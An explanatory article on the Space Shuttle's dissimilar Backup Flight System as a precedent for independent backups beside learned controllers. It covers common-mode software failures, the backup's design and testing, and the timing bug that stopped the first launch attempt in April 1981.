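# The Space Shuttle's dissimilar backup flight software as a precedent for independent backups beside learned controllers

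## Why do identical backup computers fail together?

The Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable crewed spacecraft that flew from 1981 to 2011, carried five flight computers. During launch and landing, four ran the same program, the Primary Avionics Software System (PASS). The fifth ran a separately written program, the Backup Flight System (BFS), which could bring the crew home if an error in PASS disabled the other four together. This kind of backup is called a *dissimilar backup* because it does the same safety job as the primary system but has a different design and different authors.

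Some aircraft, cars and robots now have controllers whose behaviour is learned in training rather than written by hand. Engineers usually add a check before letting such a controller steer anything heavy or fast. But the controller and its check can fail at the same time for the same reason, a problem the Shuttle's designers also faced with their system and its safeguard.

### Faults and failures

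*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is a defect in a system, such as a bad line of code. It can lie dormant for years until some input activates it and produces an *error*, which is a wrong value somewhere inside the system. A *failure* is the event in which the system delivers incorrect service, and it happens only if the error reaches the outputs. A program can therefore have a fault from the day of its release and may never fail.

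Some faults are random, such as a memory bit that sticks at one or a bit that flips under electromagnetic interference (Butler, 2008, *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a NASA introduction to the field). When a part wears out in one computer, there is no reason to expect the same part to fail in the next one at the same time. But logical mistakes in a design are in every copy from the start, because copying a program also copies its mistakes.

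### Redundancy and voting

*Redundancy* means carrying more parts than the job needs, so that the machine keeps working when some break. In an early account, *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962), Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed making three copies of each part of a computer and accepting whatever output at least two of the copies produced, a method called *voting*. Butler describes several forms of it. Computers that hold exactly the same data can compare their outputs bit by bit and use the majority value. Where the outputs are only close to one another, the system can take the middle one. Some machines vote mechanically. Each computer supplies part of the force that moves a control surface, and the healthy computers overpower the faulty one.

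The Shuttle's four primary computers compared their outputs to detect failures. This relied on the premise, stated in Cox's *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs* (2007), that identical computers given identical inputs and instructions will compute identical outputs. Any difference is then a sign that something has broken. After one computer failed, the other three could still identify a second failure by a two-to-one vote. But by the same premise, a mistake in the instructions will appear in all the computers at once, and the vote can't detect it because their outputs still match.

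Suppose that each of three computers breaks down on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others. The vote fails only if at least two computers break down on the same flight. For any given pair, the chance of that is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. There are three possible pairs, so the system fails on about three flights in a million, while a single computer fails more than 300 times as often. (The exact chance of system failure is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is the chance that one computer breaks down.)

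If all three computers have the same bug, and the conditions that trigger it arise once in 1,000 flights, all three will produce the same wrong answer on that flight. The vote will be unanimous, and the machine will act on that answer. The system will therefore fail about once in 1,000 flights, and adding more identical computers will not lower that rate.

| Arrangement | Failures from random breakdowns alone | Failures when every copy also has the bug |
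|---|---|---|
| One computer | 1 in 1,000 flights | about 2 in 1,000 flights |
| Three computers, majority vote | about 3 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Five computers, majority vote | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Even a much rarer bug would cause more failures than random breakdowns. If its trigger arose once in 100,000 flights, it would cause ten failures of the three-computer system in every million flights, while random breakdowns would cause three. Lala and Harper reported in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (1994) that designers had become so good at tolerating random hardware faults that shared causes accounted for most failures of a correctly designed fault-tolerant computer.

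The voting logic, which compares the computers and removes the bad one, can also contain design faults. Butler recalls that in flight tests of an experimental F-16 fighter, most of the problems engineers discovered came from the redundancy management, not from the parts it managed.

### Common-mode failure

A *common-mode failure* is a failure of several redundant parts at once from one shared cause. The cause can be physical, such as a single power supply or a lightning strike, and designers can deal with many physical causes by moving the parts apart. Moving computers apart does not protect them from a shared software fault. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) states that identical copies of a program offer no protection against this kind of failure when they receive identical inputs, whereas identical mechanical parts can protect one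 another because they break independently.

The Boeing 787 airliner had a clear example of this problem, which Boeing found in the laboratory before it hurt anyone. Each of the four main generator control units had a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode. (A signed 32-bit counter that ticks a hundred times a second overflows after a little over 248 days, though the regulator did not publish the counter's size.) If a crew had powered up all four units at the same time, all four would enter that mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, whatever the phase of flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described the danger in an urgent rule in the Federal Register (2015) and told operators to switch the power off at least every 120 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The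 Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that instruction with a requirement to install new software. The simultaneous failure depended on the shared starting time as well as the shared fault, because units started on different days would have failed on different days.

On 28 August 2023, NATS, the company that runs Britain's air traffic system, lost both its primary system for processing flight plans and the secondary one it kept in reserve. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority, traces the failure to a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included the code DVL, which stands for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The primary system's software confused the two places and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. As designed,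 it then shut itself off from the controllers' system to avoid passing on corrupt data. The secondary system took over, received the same plan, and shut down for the same reason. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on identical hardware. NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the secondary system was mainly meant to cover hardware and interface failures, and the arrangement was sound for that purpose. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without this combination occurring. Staff had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so in a busy period. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, although the panel found no reported safety incident that it directly caused.

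A safety check can itself cause identical computers to fail together. In June 2020, a China Airlines Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the root cause was a false alarm, in all three computers at once, from a function that compared rudder orders inside each one. The spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers stopped working, so the crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway, with everyone on board safe. Ashmore and colleagues note that this software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without a similar event. A long clean record is good evidence that software can handle the situations it has already met, but it reveals little about a rare one that would affect every copy.

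Identical copies still help against some software faults. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish "solid" faults, which the same input reliably activates, from "elusive" ones, which depend on intricate combinations of internal state and timing. A computer can often get past an elusive fault by returning to a slightly earlier state and trying again. Feeding each copy from a different sensor helps a little for a similar reason, but two healthy sensors on one aircraft measure the same air and give similar readings. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that redundant channels need separate designs and implementations to tolerate solid design faults.

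The notes to *HR-31*, a current NASA requirement for spacecraft that carry people, similarly describe software common-mode failure as the most insidious kind, because every computer meets the same unexpected condition and the voting logic cannot isolate the fault to any one of them. The notes recommend dissimilar redundancy where practical, but warn that the parts must be completely separate. If power for all of them runs through a single conduit, one cut disables them all. A pilot's manual override is also lost if it depends on part of the misbehaving software. A second design helps only to the extent that it avoids the first one's dependencies, and two teams can still make mistakes that show up on the same input.

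### A learned controller and two layers of protection

A *learned controller* is a controller whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. It is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with numerical settings that training adjusts. Its *primary safety layer* is the first check on its commands. The controller's developers generally build this layer as part of the same system, and sometimes they train it too. An *independent backup* comes from separate developers and runs alongside both. It consists of a *monitor*, which checks whether the active controller is about to cause harm, and a *fallback controller*, which is simpler and takes over if the monitor raises an alarm.

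In normal operation, the learned controller sends a command to the primary safety layer, which passes, alters or blocks it, and the result goes to the motors, brakes or control surfaces. Meanwhile, the monitor tracks the machine's state and can switch control to the fallback.

A delivery drone might estimate its height from camera images. If its training included very few flights over still water, the estimate could be far too high above a calm lake, and the learned controller would order a fast descent. The primary safety layer might have a rule against fast descents below ten metres, but if it used the same estimate, it would let the command through. The two layers would agree even though no part had broken, much as three computers with the same bug agree. A monitor with its own radar altimeter would measure the true height and hand over to a fallback controller that only levels off and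 climbs. If the monitor used the camera estimate instead, it would not intervene, even if independent programmers had written it.

An independent backup for a learned controller must detect failures that the controller and its primary safety layer both miss, early enough for the fallback controller to save the machine. It also must not make matters worse. Butler warns against letting a spacecraft's backup take control on its own, because a single backup computer fails more often than a redundant primary system and might take over from a healthy one. Butler proposes involving the crew, which works only if the crew recognises the need in time. A drone has no crew aboard, so either its monitor or a remote operator using a radio link must make that judgement.

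### The Shuttle as a test case

The Shuttle is an unusually good case for studying this question. NASA published the design of the backup and the reasons for it. The original plan had no backup, and NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* attributes the change to concern about the complexity of the primary system and about software errors that could affect all four primary computers. A failure involving the relation between the primary and backup software, which stopped the first launch attempt in April 1981, is also documented. Researchers can also study the recorded errors that engineers found in PASS and ask what the backup would have done. This record is especially important because no crew had ever used the backup when Butler wrote in 2008.

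Programmers wrote PASS by hand from written requirements, so an investigator could trace a wrong output to a line of code or a mistaken requirement. An investigator can't do this with a trained network, because its behaviour is spread over many numerical settings, and the cause of a failure may be something absent from the training data, like the drone's still water. A hand-written monitor differs more from a neural network in how it is made than BFS did from PASS. But the monitor may still use the same sensors as the network and rest on the same assumptions about where the machine will operate.

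## How was the Shuttle's backup built, and how separate was it?

### The decision to add a backup

In the Shuttle's original design, four computers flew the vehicle and a fifth did less critical jobs, such as monitoring onboard equipment. Chevers recounts in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that this design was well advanced when a blue-ribbon panel reviewed the coming Approach and Landing Tests. In these tests, a Boeing 747 would release an unpowered orbiter to glide down to a runway. The panel concluded that flying the first test without a backup was an unnecessary risk, because the scheme for synchronising the four computers was complicated and the pilots could steer only through the computers. Apollo crews had been able to fall back on an analog control system, or bypass the electronics and fire the steering jets directly.

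The computers' internal clocks ran at slightly different speeds, so the computers soon drifted apart unless they were synchronised. According to Tomayko's history of NASA's onboard computers, *Computers in Spaceflight* (1988), each computer stopped at set points in the program, sent a three-bit code to the others and waited up to four milliseconds for theirs. If a computer sent the wrong code or answered late, the others treated it as failed. Carlow's *Architecture of the Space Shuttle Primary Avionics Software System* gives the rate as about 350 exchanges a second. A mistake in this shared software could stop the whole group from working together.

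The Shuttle already carried a fifth computer that could run the backup. NASA had first wanted the Shuttle to continue its mission after two computer failures, which required five computers. It later decided that the Shuttle need only continue after one failure and return safely after a second, which required four. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, dates the idea of loading the fifth computer with a different flight program to 1976. Garman was then deputy chief of the NASA division responsible for the Shuttle's onboard software. NASA required that any backup not reduce the primary system's reliability or performance and not add significantly to the crew's training.

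*Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, by Humphrey and Price in the same NASA volume as Chevers's paper, describes three options. The first was to add more redundancy inside PASS, but its designers believed they were already taking every practical measure there. The second was to pay for another full version, written by programmers completely isolated from those who wrote PASS. NASA considered this too expensive, and much of the work would have gone into functions a backup did not need. NASA chose the third option, a backup with reduced capability written by "semi-isolated" programmers, because it added protection within the budget and schedule.

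The backup was "semi-isolated" in that IBM wrote PASS in Houston, while Rockwell International, which built the orbiter, developed the backup in Downey, California. NASA had considered and rejected complete isolation, so the BFS was a compromise in both independence and capability.

Humphrey and Price explain that NASA did not rely on more testing alone, because by their estimate, testing every combination of branches in PASS would have taken more than 10,000 years on the fastest computers of the day.

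### From 12,000 words to almost 100,000

The first backup had only about 12,000 32-bit words of code, of which about 6,000 controlled the flight. The early ground rule was that it should hold the orbiter steady long enough for the crew to bail out. Chevers remembers the work as close to ideal, with fewer than 50 people and a dedicated set of test hardware. The team accepted a change only if it was necessary and brought a significant improvement. Jenkins's *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle* reports that an F-8 research jet made eight flights with the backup software in March and April 1977 and practised landing approaches.

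The two papers in the NASA volume differ on who built this version. Chevers writes that Rockwell received the work through an amendment to its vehicle contract. Humphrey and Price write that the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, which had developed the Apollo flight software, designed and developed the program. They add that Rockwell essentially started anew for the orbital flights. Both accounts could be right if Draper did the programming under Rockwell's contract, but neither paper describes such an arrangement.

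For orbital flight, the backup had to work during both ascent and descent. In some emergencies the Shuttle would have to circle the Earth once, or reach orbit, before landing, so the backup also needed its own guidance and navigation. It grew to almost 100,000 words, compared with more than 400,000 in PASS for the first flight.

This comparison makes the backup look smaller than it was in use. Each computer could hold only 106,496 words, so IBM divided PASS into eight loads for different phases and jobs, which the computers read from tape as needed. Tomayko puts the ascent load at about 105,000 words. The backup had to fit ascent, emergency returns and entry into a single load, because NASA wanted it to stay in its computer from before lift-off and not depend on the tape units. During a launch, the backup program was therefore nearly as large as the program in each primary computer, and was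 no longer the simple, thoroughly testable program the panel had asked for.

Rockwell shared the work on the larger program with two other organisations. Draper programmed guidance, navigation and flight control. Intermetrics, a company founded by former Apollo programmers, wrote the software for monitoring onboard systems, for event sequences such as separating the boosters, and for ground checkout. Rockwell wrote the operating system and the displays, and was responsible for integrating and verifying the whole program.

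The three parts depended on one another more than the plan allowed for. Draper had to guess how Rockwell's operating system, which did not exist yet, would handle timing. Intermetrics could not test its sequences in motion until Draper wrote the guidance events that triggered them, and Rockwell spent so much time on integration problems that its work on the operating system suffered. NASA and Rockwell had also decided not to build a development facility for the backup, which made sense for a small program that would fly only in the landing tests. But for the orbital version, the backup team had to compete with the PASS team for time in existing facilities. Chevers's main lesson was that nobody should attempt a program of this size again without first having the facilities in place.

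NASA first planned to remove the backup after the landing tests, then after the orbital test flights. Near the end of those flights, it studied PASS's discrepancy reports. Humphrey and Price write that the number of reports rose and fell with the number of software changes, but that even when there were few changes, the reports declined gradually instead of stopping. NASA expected many more changes for future missions, so it kept the backup.

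### How the backup kept up with PASS

The BFS did its own guidance, navigation and control calculations throughout ascent and entry, but its flight commands did not reach the engines or control surfaces. The Shuttle's computers exchanged messages with its equipment over shared cables called data buses. Switching units called Backup Flight Controllers sent the backup computer an electrical signal that blocked it from transmitting on the flight-critical buses. According to NASA's *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook* (1994), a computer blocked this way could not transmit on those buses whatever its software ordered. The backup did manage some equipment during ascent and entry, such as antennas and cooling equipment, because no primary computer did those jobs in those phases.

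The backup needed an up-to-date estimate of the Shuttle's position, speed and attitude so that it could take over at any moment. It got the sensor readings by *listening*, which means receiving data on a bus without transmitting. For example, when a PASS computer requested a reading from a gyroscope, the backup computer also received the reply over the bus.

The designers had to keep a failing PASS from corrupting the backup, a danger they called "pollution". They limited the connection in several ways, which Humphrey and Price describe:

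- The backup had a time window for each group of sensor data and checked whether PASS requested the data when expected. Garman explains that if a request came at an unexpected time, the backup stopped accepting any data from the bus concerned.
- PASS also sent the backup a small amount of its own data, such as the cycle count that the backup needed to stay in step. Each PASS computer sent a copy, and the backup took a vote among the copies.
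- The backup then checked whether the winning value was reasonable.
- No data produced by the backup's software went to PASS, so an error in the backup could not spread to the primary computers by that route.

The vote protected the backup from a single faulty PASS computer. The backup's only protection against a software fault common to all four was the reasonableness check.

To listen, the BFS also needed PASS to be predictable, which it was not designed to be. PASS gave the processor to the most urgent task, interrupting others if necessary, so it could cope with temporary overloads by delaying less important work. The BFS instead gave each task a fixed time slot. *Rockwell International's Backup Flight Software Users Guide (1988)* describes a 960-millisecond cycle made up of twenty-four 40-millisecond cycles. Rockwell had argued for a similar design for PASS from 1973 to 1975, but NASA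 sided with IBM.

IBM had to schedule almost all of PASS's repeating tasks from a common cycle counter so that its data requests came at regular times and the backup could follow them. Garman writes that the change at first made PASS more efficient. But it came late in a difficult development. A few tasks still started independently of the counter, which contributed to the timing error that stopped the April 1981 launch attempt.

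NASA had required that the backup not harm the primary system, and Garman doubted that it met this condition. In 1981, he accepted that the backup gave better protection against a software fault common to the four computers, and he reported that almost everyone on the primary side felt more comfortable with it there. He also reported that people on the project still argued about whether the whole system was any more reliable than a mature PASS would have been alone. Garman later told Tomayko that adding the backup had probably done more harm than good, because of the compromises in PASS and because its developers felt less pressure once their software was no longer solely responsible for the crew's survival. He was an experienced manager on the primary side, but no measurement of the net effect supports or refutes his judgements.

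### Handing over control

Only the crew could engage the backup. In 1971, Draper had proposed a Shuttle computer system with automatic switching to a full backup, but designers later dropped the idea because a software fault could trigger the switch too early. On the Shuttle, the commander or pilot pressed a button on the hand controller used for steering. The process then went as follows, according to Humphrey and Price and to Prust, Ewell and Hinsdale (1988), in *Assessment of the Backup Flight System FMEA/CIL*, an independent study of how the backup's hardware could fail:

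1. The button sent three signals through the switching units. The backup computer accepted the request only if at least two arrived and the block on its transmissions was off.
2. The backup took control of the flight-critical buses, and the software in all the PASS computers halted.
3. The backup restarted its software and read the current state of the equipment from the buses. It used these readings to avoid a sudden movement of the engines or control surfaces that could endanger the vehicle.
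4. It checked whether critical sequences, such as the commands for separating a stage, had run correctly. Cutting off PASS could interrupt one of these halfway through, so if a sequence was incomplete, the backup issued the whole sequence again.

The same restart method let the backup try to recover from errors of its own, both before and after engagement.

After switching to the backup, the crew could not return to PASS during ascent or entry, because reloading the primary computers was practical only in orbit or on the ground. If the Shuttle reached a stable orbit on the backup, the plan was to reload them there and use PASS to come home, according to *Data Processing*, part of NASA's book on the Shuttle's electronics. The crew had good reason to hesitate before pressing the button, because they might exchange four working computers for one.

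The crew also had little time to engage the backup. Before engagement, it could obtain sensor data only when PASS requested it. If PASS stopped requesting data, or requested it at the wrong times, the backup had to calculate the Shuttle's position from its last good data. *Data Processing System Principles and Interfaces*, a NASA training workbook (Erminger and O'Roark, 1987), gives the limits in the flight rules. The crew were not to engage the backup if it had not tracked PASS for 10 seconds during powered ascent, or for 45 seconds during entry and gliding flight. The workbook calls these figures ballpark estimates and warns that the backup's position could be wrong after only 10 seconds if it lost track while the Shuttle was reversing its bank during entry.

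Within those limits, the rules called for engaging the backup if all the PASS computers stopped, if the group split into four computers working separately, or if the commander judged that the crew had lost control of the vehicle. During the first 90 seconds of ascent, a diverging trajectory was reason enough to engage it, because planners did not believe the crew could fly the vehicle by hand under such high aerodynamic loads. Certain failures of electrical power, displays or sensors ruled out using the backup.

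If a PASS computer failed, the Shuttle could lose the group of sensors and controls that computer commanded. Once successfully engaged, the backup could command all the groups, so it could recover any whose own hardware still worked.

But the crew would also lose many capabilities by switching to the backup. It flew automatically only until the main engines shut down during ascent, and after that the pilots had to steer by its instruments. It could not land the orbiter automatically, and it stopped calculating guidance at 2,000 feet, so the pilots had to land by eye from there. It also ran on only one computer, so it could not compare its results with another machine's.

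Prust and colleagues found that the backup was much more vulnerable than PASS to faulty sensors. The Shuttle had three inertial measurement units, which track motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the backup normally used the middle of their three readings. If it lost communication with unit 2 or 3, it switched to unit 1, even if unit 1 was sending wrong readings. A simple communication fault in unit 2 or 3 could therefore let a hidden fault in unit 1 affect all of the backup's guidance and control.

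### What was separate and what was shared

The main similarities and differences between the two systems were as follows.

| Feature | PASS | BFS | Different or shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | IBM, in Houston | Rockwell, with Draper and Intermetrics | Different |
| NASA management | Onboard software division | An engineering directorate | Different |
| Operating system | IBM's | Rockwell's | Different |
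| Scheduling | By priority, with interruptions | Fixed time slots | Different |
| Scope | Whole mission, in eight loads | Ascent, entry and some emergency returns, in one load | Different |
| Sensor fault detection | Extensive | Simple | Different |
| Functional requirements | Full set | Mostly the same, with functions left out | Largely shared |
| Guidance and navigation methods | Full set | Same ascent guidance laws and navigation filter | Largely shared |
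| Language and compiler | HAL/S, with a compiler by Intermetrics | The same | Shared |
| Computer | IBM AP-101 | The same model | Shared |
| Sensors and flight-critical buses | Orbiter's set | The same set, with some sensors unused | Shared |
| Requests for sensor data before engagement | Made by PASS | Made by PASS | Shared |

The backup was most separate from PASS in its operating system, which Rockwell redesigned so that a fault in the PASS software would not also affect the backup. The synchronising scheme that had worried the panel was part of PASS's operating system. The backup ran on a single computer, so it did not have to synchronise with identical partners. It was therefore well protected against a mistake in that part of PASS, except that it had to stay in step with PASS until the crew engaged it.

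The two programs were less separate in their requirements, which set the rules for flying the vehicle. Sources differ on how much those requirements had in common. Jenkins writes that the backup had its own requirements and reused no code from PASS. Garman writes that the two programs used the same requirements specifications, and Rockwell International describes the backup's functional requirements as the same as those for PASS, with some key exceptions. The backup did have its own requirements documents, but Humphrey and Price report that its developers had to review all the existing PASS requirements and changes to see which ones applied. Much of the content was therefore the same.

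Rockwell, which built the backup, also helped specify PASS. According to Tomayko, it wrote the most detailed level of requirements for PASS, down to each module's calculations, inputs and outputs, and IBM coded from them. IBM's engineers complained that Rockwell specified how to do things as well as what to do. If Rockwell's engineers misunderstood how the orbiter would behave, IBM could faithfully program that mistake into PASS, and Rockwell's backup team could start with the same misunderstanding.

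Draper had a similar double role. It advised NASA on the primary software, drafted an early version of the detailed requirements, and suggested synchronising the primary computers whenever they took in or sent out data. It then programmed the backup's guidance, navigation and flight control. Different people may have worked on the two programs, but both programs drew on the same expertise.

The backup's methods also closely matched those of PASS. According to Rockwell International, the basic ascent guidance laws were identical in both programs because the requirements were the same. Both programs used the same Kalman filter algorithm, which estimates position and speed by combining predicted motion with imperfect sensor readings. Separate coding could protect the crew from a programmer's mistake in one version of such an equation, but not from an equation that was wrong for the conditions.

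PASS and the backup also shared a compiler, which translates HAL/S into computer instructions, so a compiler bug could in principle introduce errors into both programs even if the programmers made no mistakes. A few days before the seventh Shuttle flight in June 1983, an IBM employee discovered a bug in the compiler's latest release. IBM had already recompiled more than 200 PASS modules with that release, and all of them had to pass a check before the launch. Most of the PASS operating system avoided this risk because IBM had written it in assembly language, which does not go through the HAL/S compiler.

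NASA had practical reasons to accept much of this sharing. A second set of sensors or a different computer would have added weight, cost and development work, and a backup that behaved very differently would have required more crew training. NASA designed the backup to protect against software faults in PASS, so the shared hardware mattered less than the shared requirements and methods.

### Testing the backup

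For the landing tests, Rockwell and Intermetrics wrote a simulation of the backup that ran on a ground computer. They gave the simulation and a real flight computer the same inputs and compared the results, accepting differences only in the last two bits of each 32-bit word. The team also flew hundreds of simulated flights. Most started from an abnormal condition and checked whether the backup could bring the orbiter onto a stable path. Each test was short, so the team could run five or six in an hour.

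For orbital flight, Draper ran the actual backup code in a simulator and recorded the outputs on tape. Rockwell then ran the assembled program on a flight computer in Downey with the same inputs and compared about 25 points during ascent and 20 during descent. Chevers calls the backup a "virtual basket case" during the first six months of this work. At times, the results differed so much that engineers could not tell whether they came from the same program. One main cause was that Draper and Rockwell used different starting values, and as many as five or six versions of the data were in circulation at once.

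This method could miss problems in the timing between modules, because Draper's simulator did not run in real time. It also used the same flight code on both sides of the comparison, so a match showed that the flight computer was running the program properly, but not that the program's equations were right.

Comparing the backup with PASS could have provided a more independent check, and the team began to do so as its tools improved. But NASA had told the backup team to use as much data from the PASS tests as possible to save money, an arrangement known as "piggyback". In one test case, the outputs of the two programs agreed very closely, but both were wrong. Chevers does not describe the error but says that it would not have had a major effect on the flight. The error convinced the team to do some analysis of its own, and the team began to spot-check more test cases.

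Like a vote among identical computers, the comparison could not reveal an error that both programs shared. Chevers blames the lack of completely independent analysis, so the case is at least as much about how the team checked the programs as about how it wrote them. This single case does not show how often the two programs shared an error.

Another weakness of the reused PASS tests was that most began in normal flight. The crew would engage the backup only after a massive failure of the primary system, when the Shuttle might already be at the edge of the conditions PASS could handle. Chevers reports that the team had run very few tests from such states, so it devised about 100 "stress cases" and combined them into 37 test runs at laboratories in Downey and Houston. Engineers analysed all the results by hand. The backup passed all but a few runs, and the team attributed the failures to procedural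 errors or to misunderstandings about what the test was meant to do.

NASA also planned to engage the backup in orbit and use it to fire the orbiter's manoeuvring engines. It cancelled this test in 1982, partly because the flight schedule was full and partly because managers already trusted the system.

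## Why did the first Shuttle launch attempt stop?

NASA called off the first attempt to launch the Shuttle into orbit, on 10 April 1981, because the backup computer could not follow all of the primary computers' requests for data. According to NASA's anniversary account, *40 Years Ago*, controllers switched the five computers aboard *Columbia* to their launch programs about 20 minutes before the planned lift-off. Randy Stone, the flight controller responsible for the computers, saw the four primary computers switch properly. The backup switched too, but it could not communicate with two of the four. Engineers returned all five to their previous mode, in which they worked together normally, then tried the switch again with the same result.

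Stone could not explain the fault, so he could not rule out that it would recur in flight. The flight director called off the launch a little more than three hours after the original launch time. By then the astronauts, John Young and Robert Crippen, had spent nearly six hours in the cockpit.

### Which computers disagreed?

The four primary computers agreed with one another throughout, but all four had the same timing error, so comparing them could not reveal it. Garman writes that PASS had been operating perfectly for almost 30 hours of countdown and checkout. Short histories often misplace the fault. One web page, *Columbia launch scrubbed*, states that some of the redundant computers failed to synchronise with each other. AmericaSpace's *‘When You Got Debts’* (2021) correctly reports that the backup software could not synchronise with the primary set, but places the problem in one of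 the computers.

The Shuttle's critical data buses were grouped in four pairs called *strings*, and each string carried a share of the sensors and controls. *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* (Spector and Gifford, 1984), an interview with the IBM engineers who built PASS, explains that computer 1 normally commanded string 1, computer 2 commanded string 2, and so on. On 10 April the backup stopped accepting data from strings 1 and 3, so it seemed to the controllers that it had lost contact with two computers.

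Strings 1 and 3 each had a device that received radio commands from Mission Control. PASS regularly *polled* these uplink devices, meaning it checked whether a command had arrived. The polls reached the buses one 40-millisecond cycle earlier than the backup's schedule allowed, and none arrived at the expected time. To protect against a failing PASS, the backup ignored any bus with unexpected requests on it.

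The accounts differ on how much data the backup lost. Garman writes that it never really started listening to anything on the two strings. Bill Spotz, one of the IBM engineers, told Spector and Gifford that the backup received all the flight-critical sensor data properly and stopped tracking only the buses with the uplink errors. Both accounts agree that early polling was the trigger.

### How the first computer set the wrong start time

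The error arose about 30 hours before the planned launch, when technicians switched on the first primary computer. That computer had to choose a start time for a high-priority process that would keep the cycle count for almost everything else in PASS. The programmers wanted the count to line up with the Shuttle's telemetry, the stream of measurements it sent to the ground, to make the data easier to analyse after a flight. The computer therefore read the time from the telemetry system, worked out where that system was in its cycle, and calculated a matching start time slightly in the future.

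To check that this moment was still in the future, the computer needed the current time. PASS took it from the first entry in its *timer queue*, the operating system's list of times at which processes were due to start, because the computers' own clocks differed very slightly. If each computer had used its own clock for something due on the first cycle after 3:00, one might have read 2:59.999 and waited while another read 3:00.001 and acted. Hundreds of processes started every second, so the first entry in the queue was always only slightly ahead of the real time, and it was identical in every computer.

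The first computer switched on was an exception. It had no processes running yet, so its queue should have been empty. When the queue was empty, the software used the computer's own clock, which was safe because there was no other computer to synchronize with.

This rule was correct when IBM wrote it for the landing tests. Two later changes undermined it:

1. IBM changed the software that set up the data buses, to give the crew more control over the computers' configuration and to help the computers share certain buses. The new version used a common subroutine that contained a short delay, and the delay put an entry in the timer queue. The queue was no longer empty when the first computer calculated its start time, so the computer took that entry as the current time. The delay was only 50 milliseconds, and the mistake had no effect.
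2. PASS also used the subroutine after some reconfigurations in flight, where the work that followed the delay could coincide with critical flight control work and briefly overload the computer. To separate the two, IBM lengthened the delay to 80 milliseconds. The first computer's idea of the current time could now be far enough ahead to overtake the start time.

Tony Macina of IBM dates these changes to 1978 and 1979, while Garman places the first about two years before the flight and the second about one year before. The second change was a repair and altered only one number.

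If PASS scheduled a repeating process to start at a time already past, the operating system delayed the start by however many whole cycles were needed to put it in the future. Garman compares this to setting an alarm clock for an hour that has just passed, so that it rings twelve hours later. This time, the system delayed the start by one cycle.

The timeline below shows the effect. The clock readings and the cycle number are invented for illustration, but the 80-millisecond delay and the 40-millisecond cycle are real.

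| Clock (milliseconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | The first computer has calculated a start time of 1,070, in line with telemetry. The bus subroutine has left an entry of 1,080 in the timer queue. |
| 1,000 | The computer takes 1,080 as the current time. By that reading, the start time passed 10 milliseconds ago. |
| 1,000 | The operating system moves the start one cycle later, to 1,110. |
| 1,070 | The count should begin here. Uplink polling, which PASS schedules separately, still keeps to this timing. |
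| 1,110 | The main process starts and begins the count at cycle 0, one cycle late. |
| 1,270 | PASS polls the uplink devices, as it should five cycles after 1,070. By the late count, this is only cycle 4. |
| 1,310 | The late count reaches cycle 5, when the backup expects the poll. No poll comes. |

The mismatch in the last two rows recurred at every poll, but nobody could see it until the crew's backup computer joined the others shortly before launch. With the old 50-millisecond delay, the queue entry would have been 1,050, so the start time of 1,070 would still have been in the future and the count would have begun correctly.

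Whether the error occurred depended on exactly when the first computer did the calculation. Spotz explained that the longer delay opened a window of 15 milliseconds in every second, which is a chance of about 1 in 67. Such a window could open if, for example, a suitable start time came once a second and the computer always chose one at least 65 milliseconds ahead. An entry 50 milliseconds ahead would then always come before the chosen start, but an entry 80 milliseconds ahead would come after it whenever the start was in the 15-millisecond range between 65 and 80 milliseconds away.

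The other three primary computers joined the first one's schedule when technicians switched them on, and the backup took its cycle count from PASS, so all five computers were one cycle late. The uplink polls were among the few activities that happened on time, and they looked early because almost everything else was late.

### How engineers found the fault and cleared it

At first, almost everyone suspected the backup because it had failed to join the other computers. That changed about an hour later, when IBM began examining copies of the primary computers' memory. The error logs soon showed that PASS was polling the uplink devices on the wrong cycle relative to its other requests. According to Spotz, the engineers knew this before NASA called off the launch, but the news had not yet spread.

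Engineers left *Columbia*'s computers running after the launch attempt so that they could study them. Garman recalls that experts gathered in one room, talked through the symptoms, and understood most of the problem by early afternoon. The decisive clue was that PASS had never been aligned with the telemetry, even for one cycle, so the error must have occurred when the first computer started. The ground systems had not raised an alarm because they did not need PASS and the telemetry to be aligned. The finding also ruled out a later timing slip while all four computers were running together, which would have been more worrying because the cause could have been a fault that might recur in flight.

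Switching programs had not helped because PASS kept its timing, right or wrong, through each switch. Only a complete restart would make the first computer calculate a new start time. Someone suggested a restart on Friday morning, but engineers did not consider it safe while the computers were helping to manage a fully fuelled vehicle on the pad.

Engineers restarted the computers that night, and the problem disappeared. A restart had a 66 in 67 chance of working, and they could check the result by comparing PASS with telemetry or by switching on the backup. Once the timing was right, PASS would keep it right for the whole flight, so NASA launched *Columbia* on Sunday 12 April.

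According to NASA's anniversary account, a software update fixed the fault, and Chevers also mentions a modification. But Spotz told Spector and Gifford that NASA flew the mission without changing the software, and Garman writes that the restart cleared the fault. Spotz and Garman are more credible on this point because both describe the diagnosis in detail and nobody yet knew what to change.

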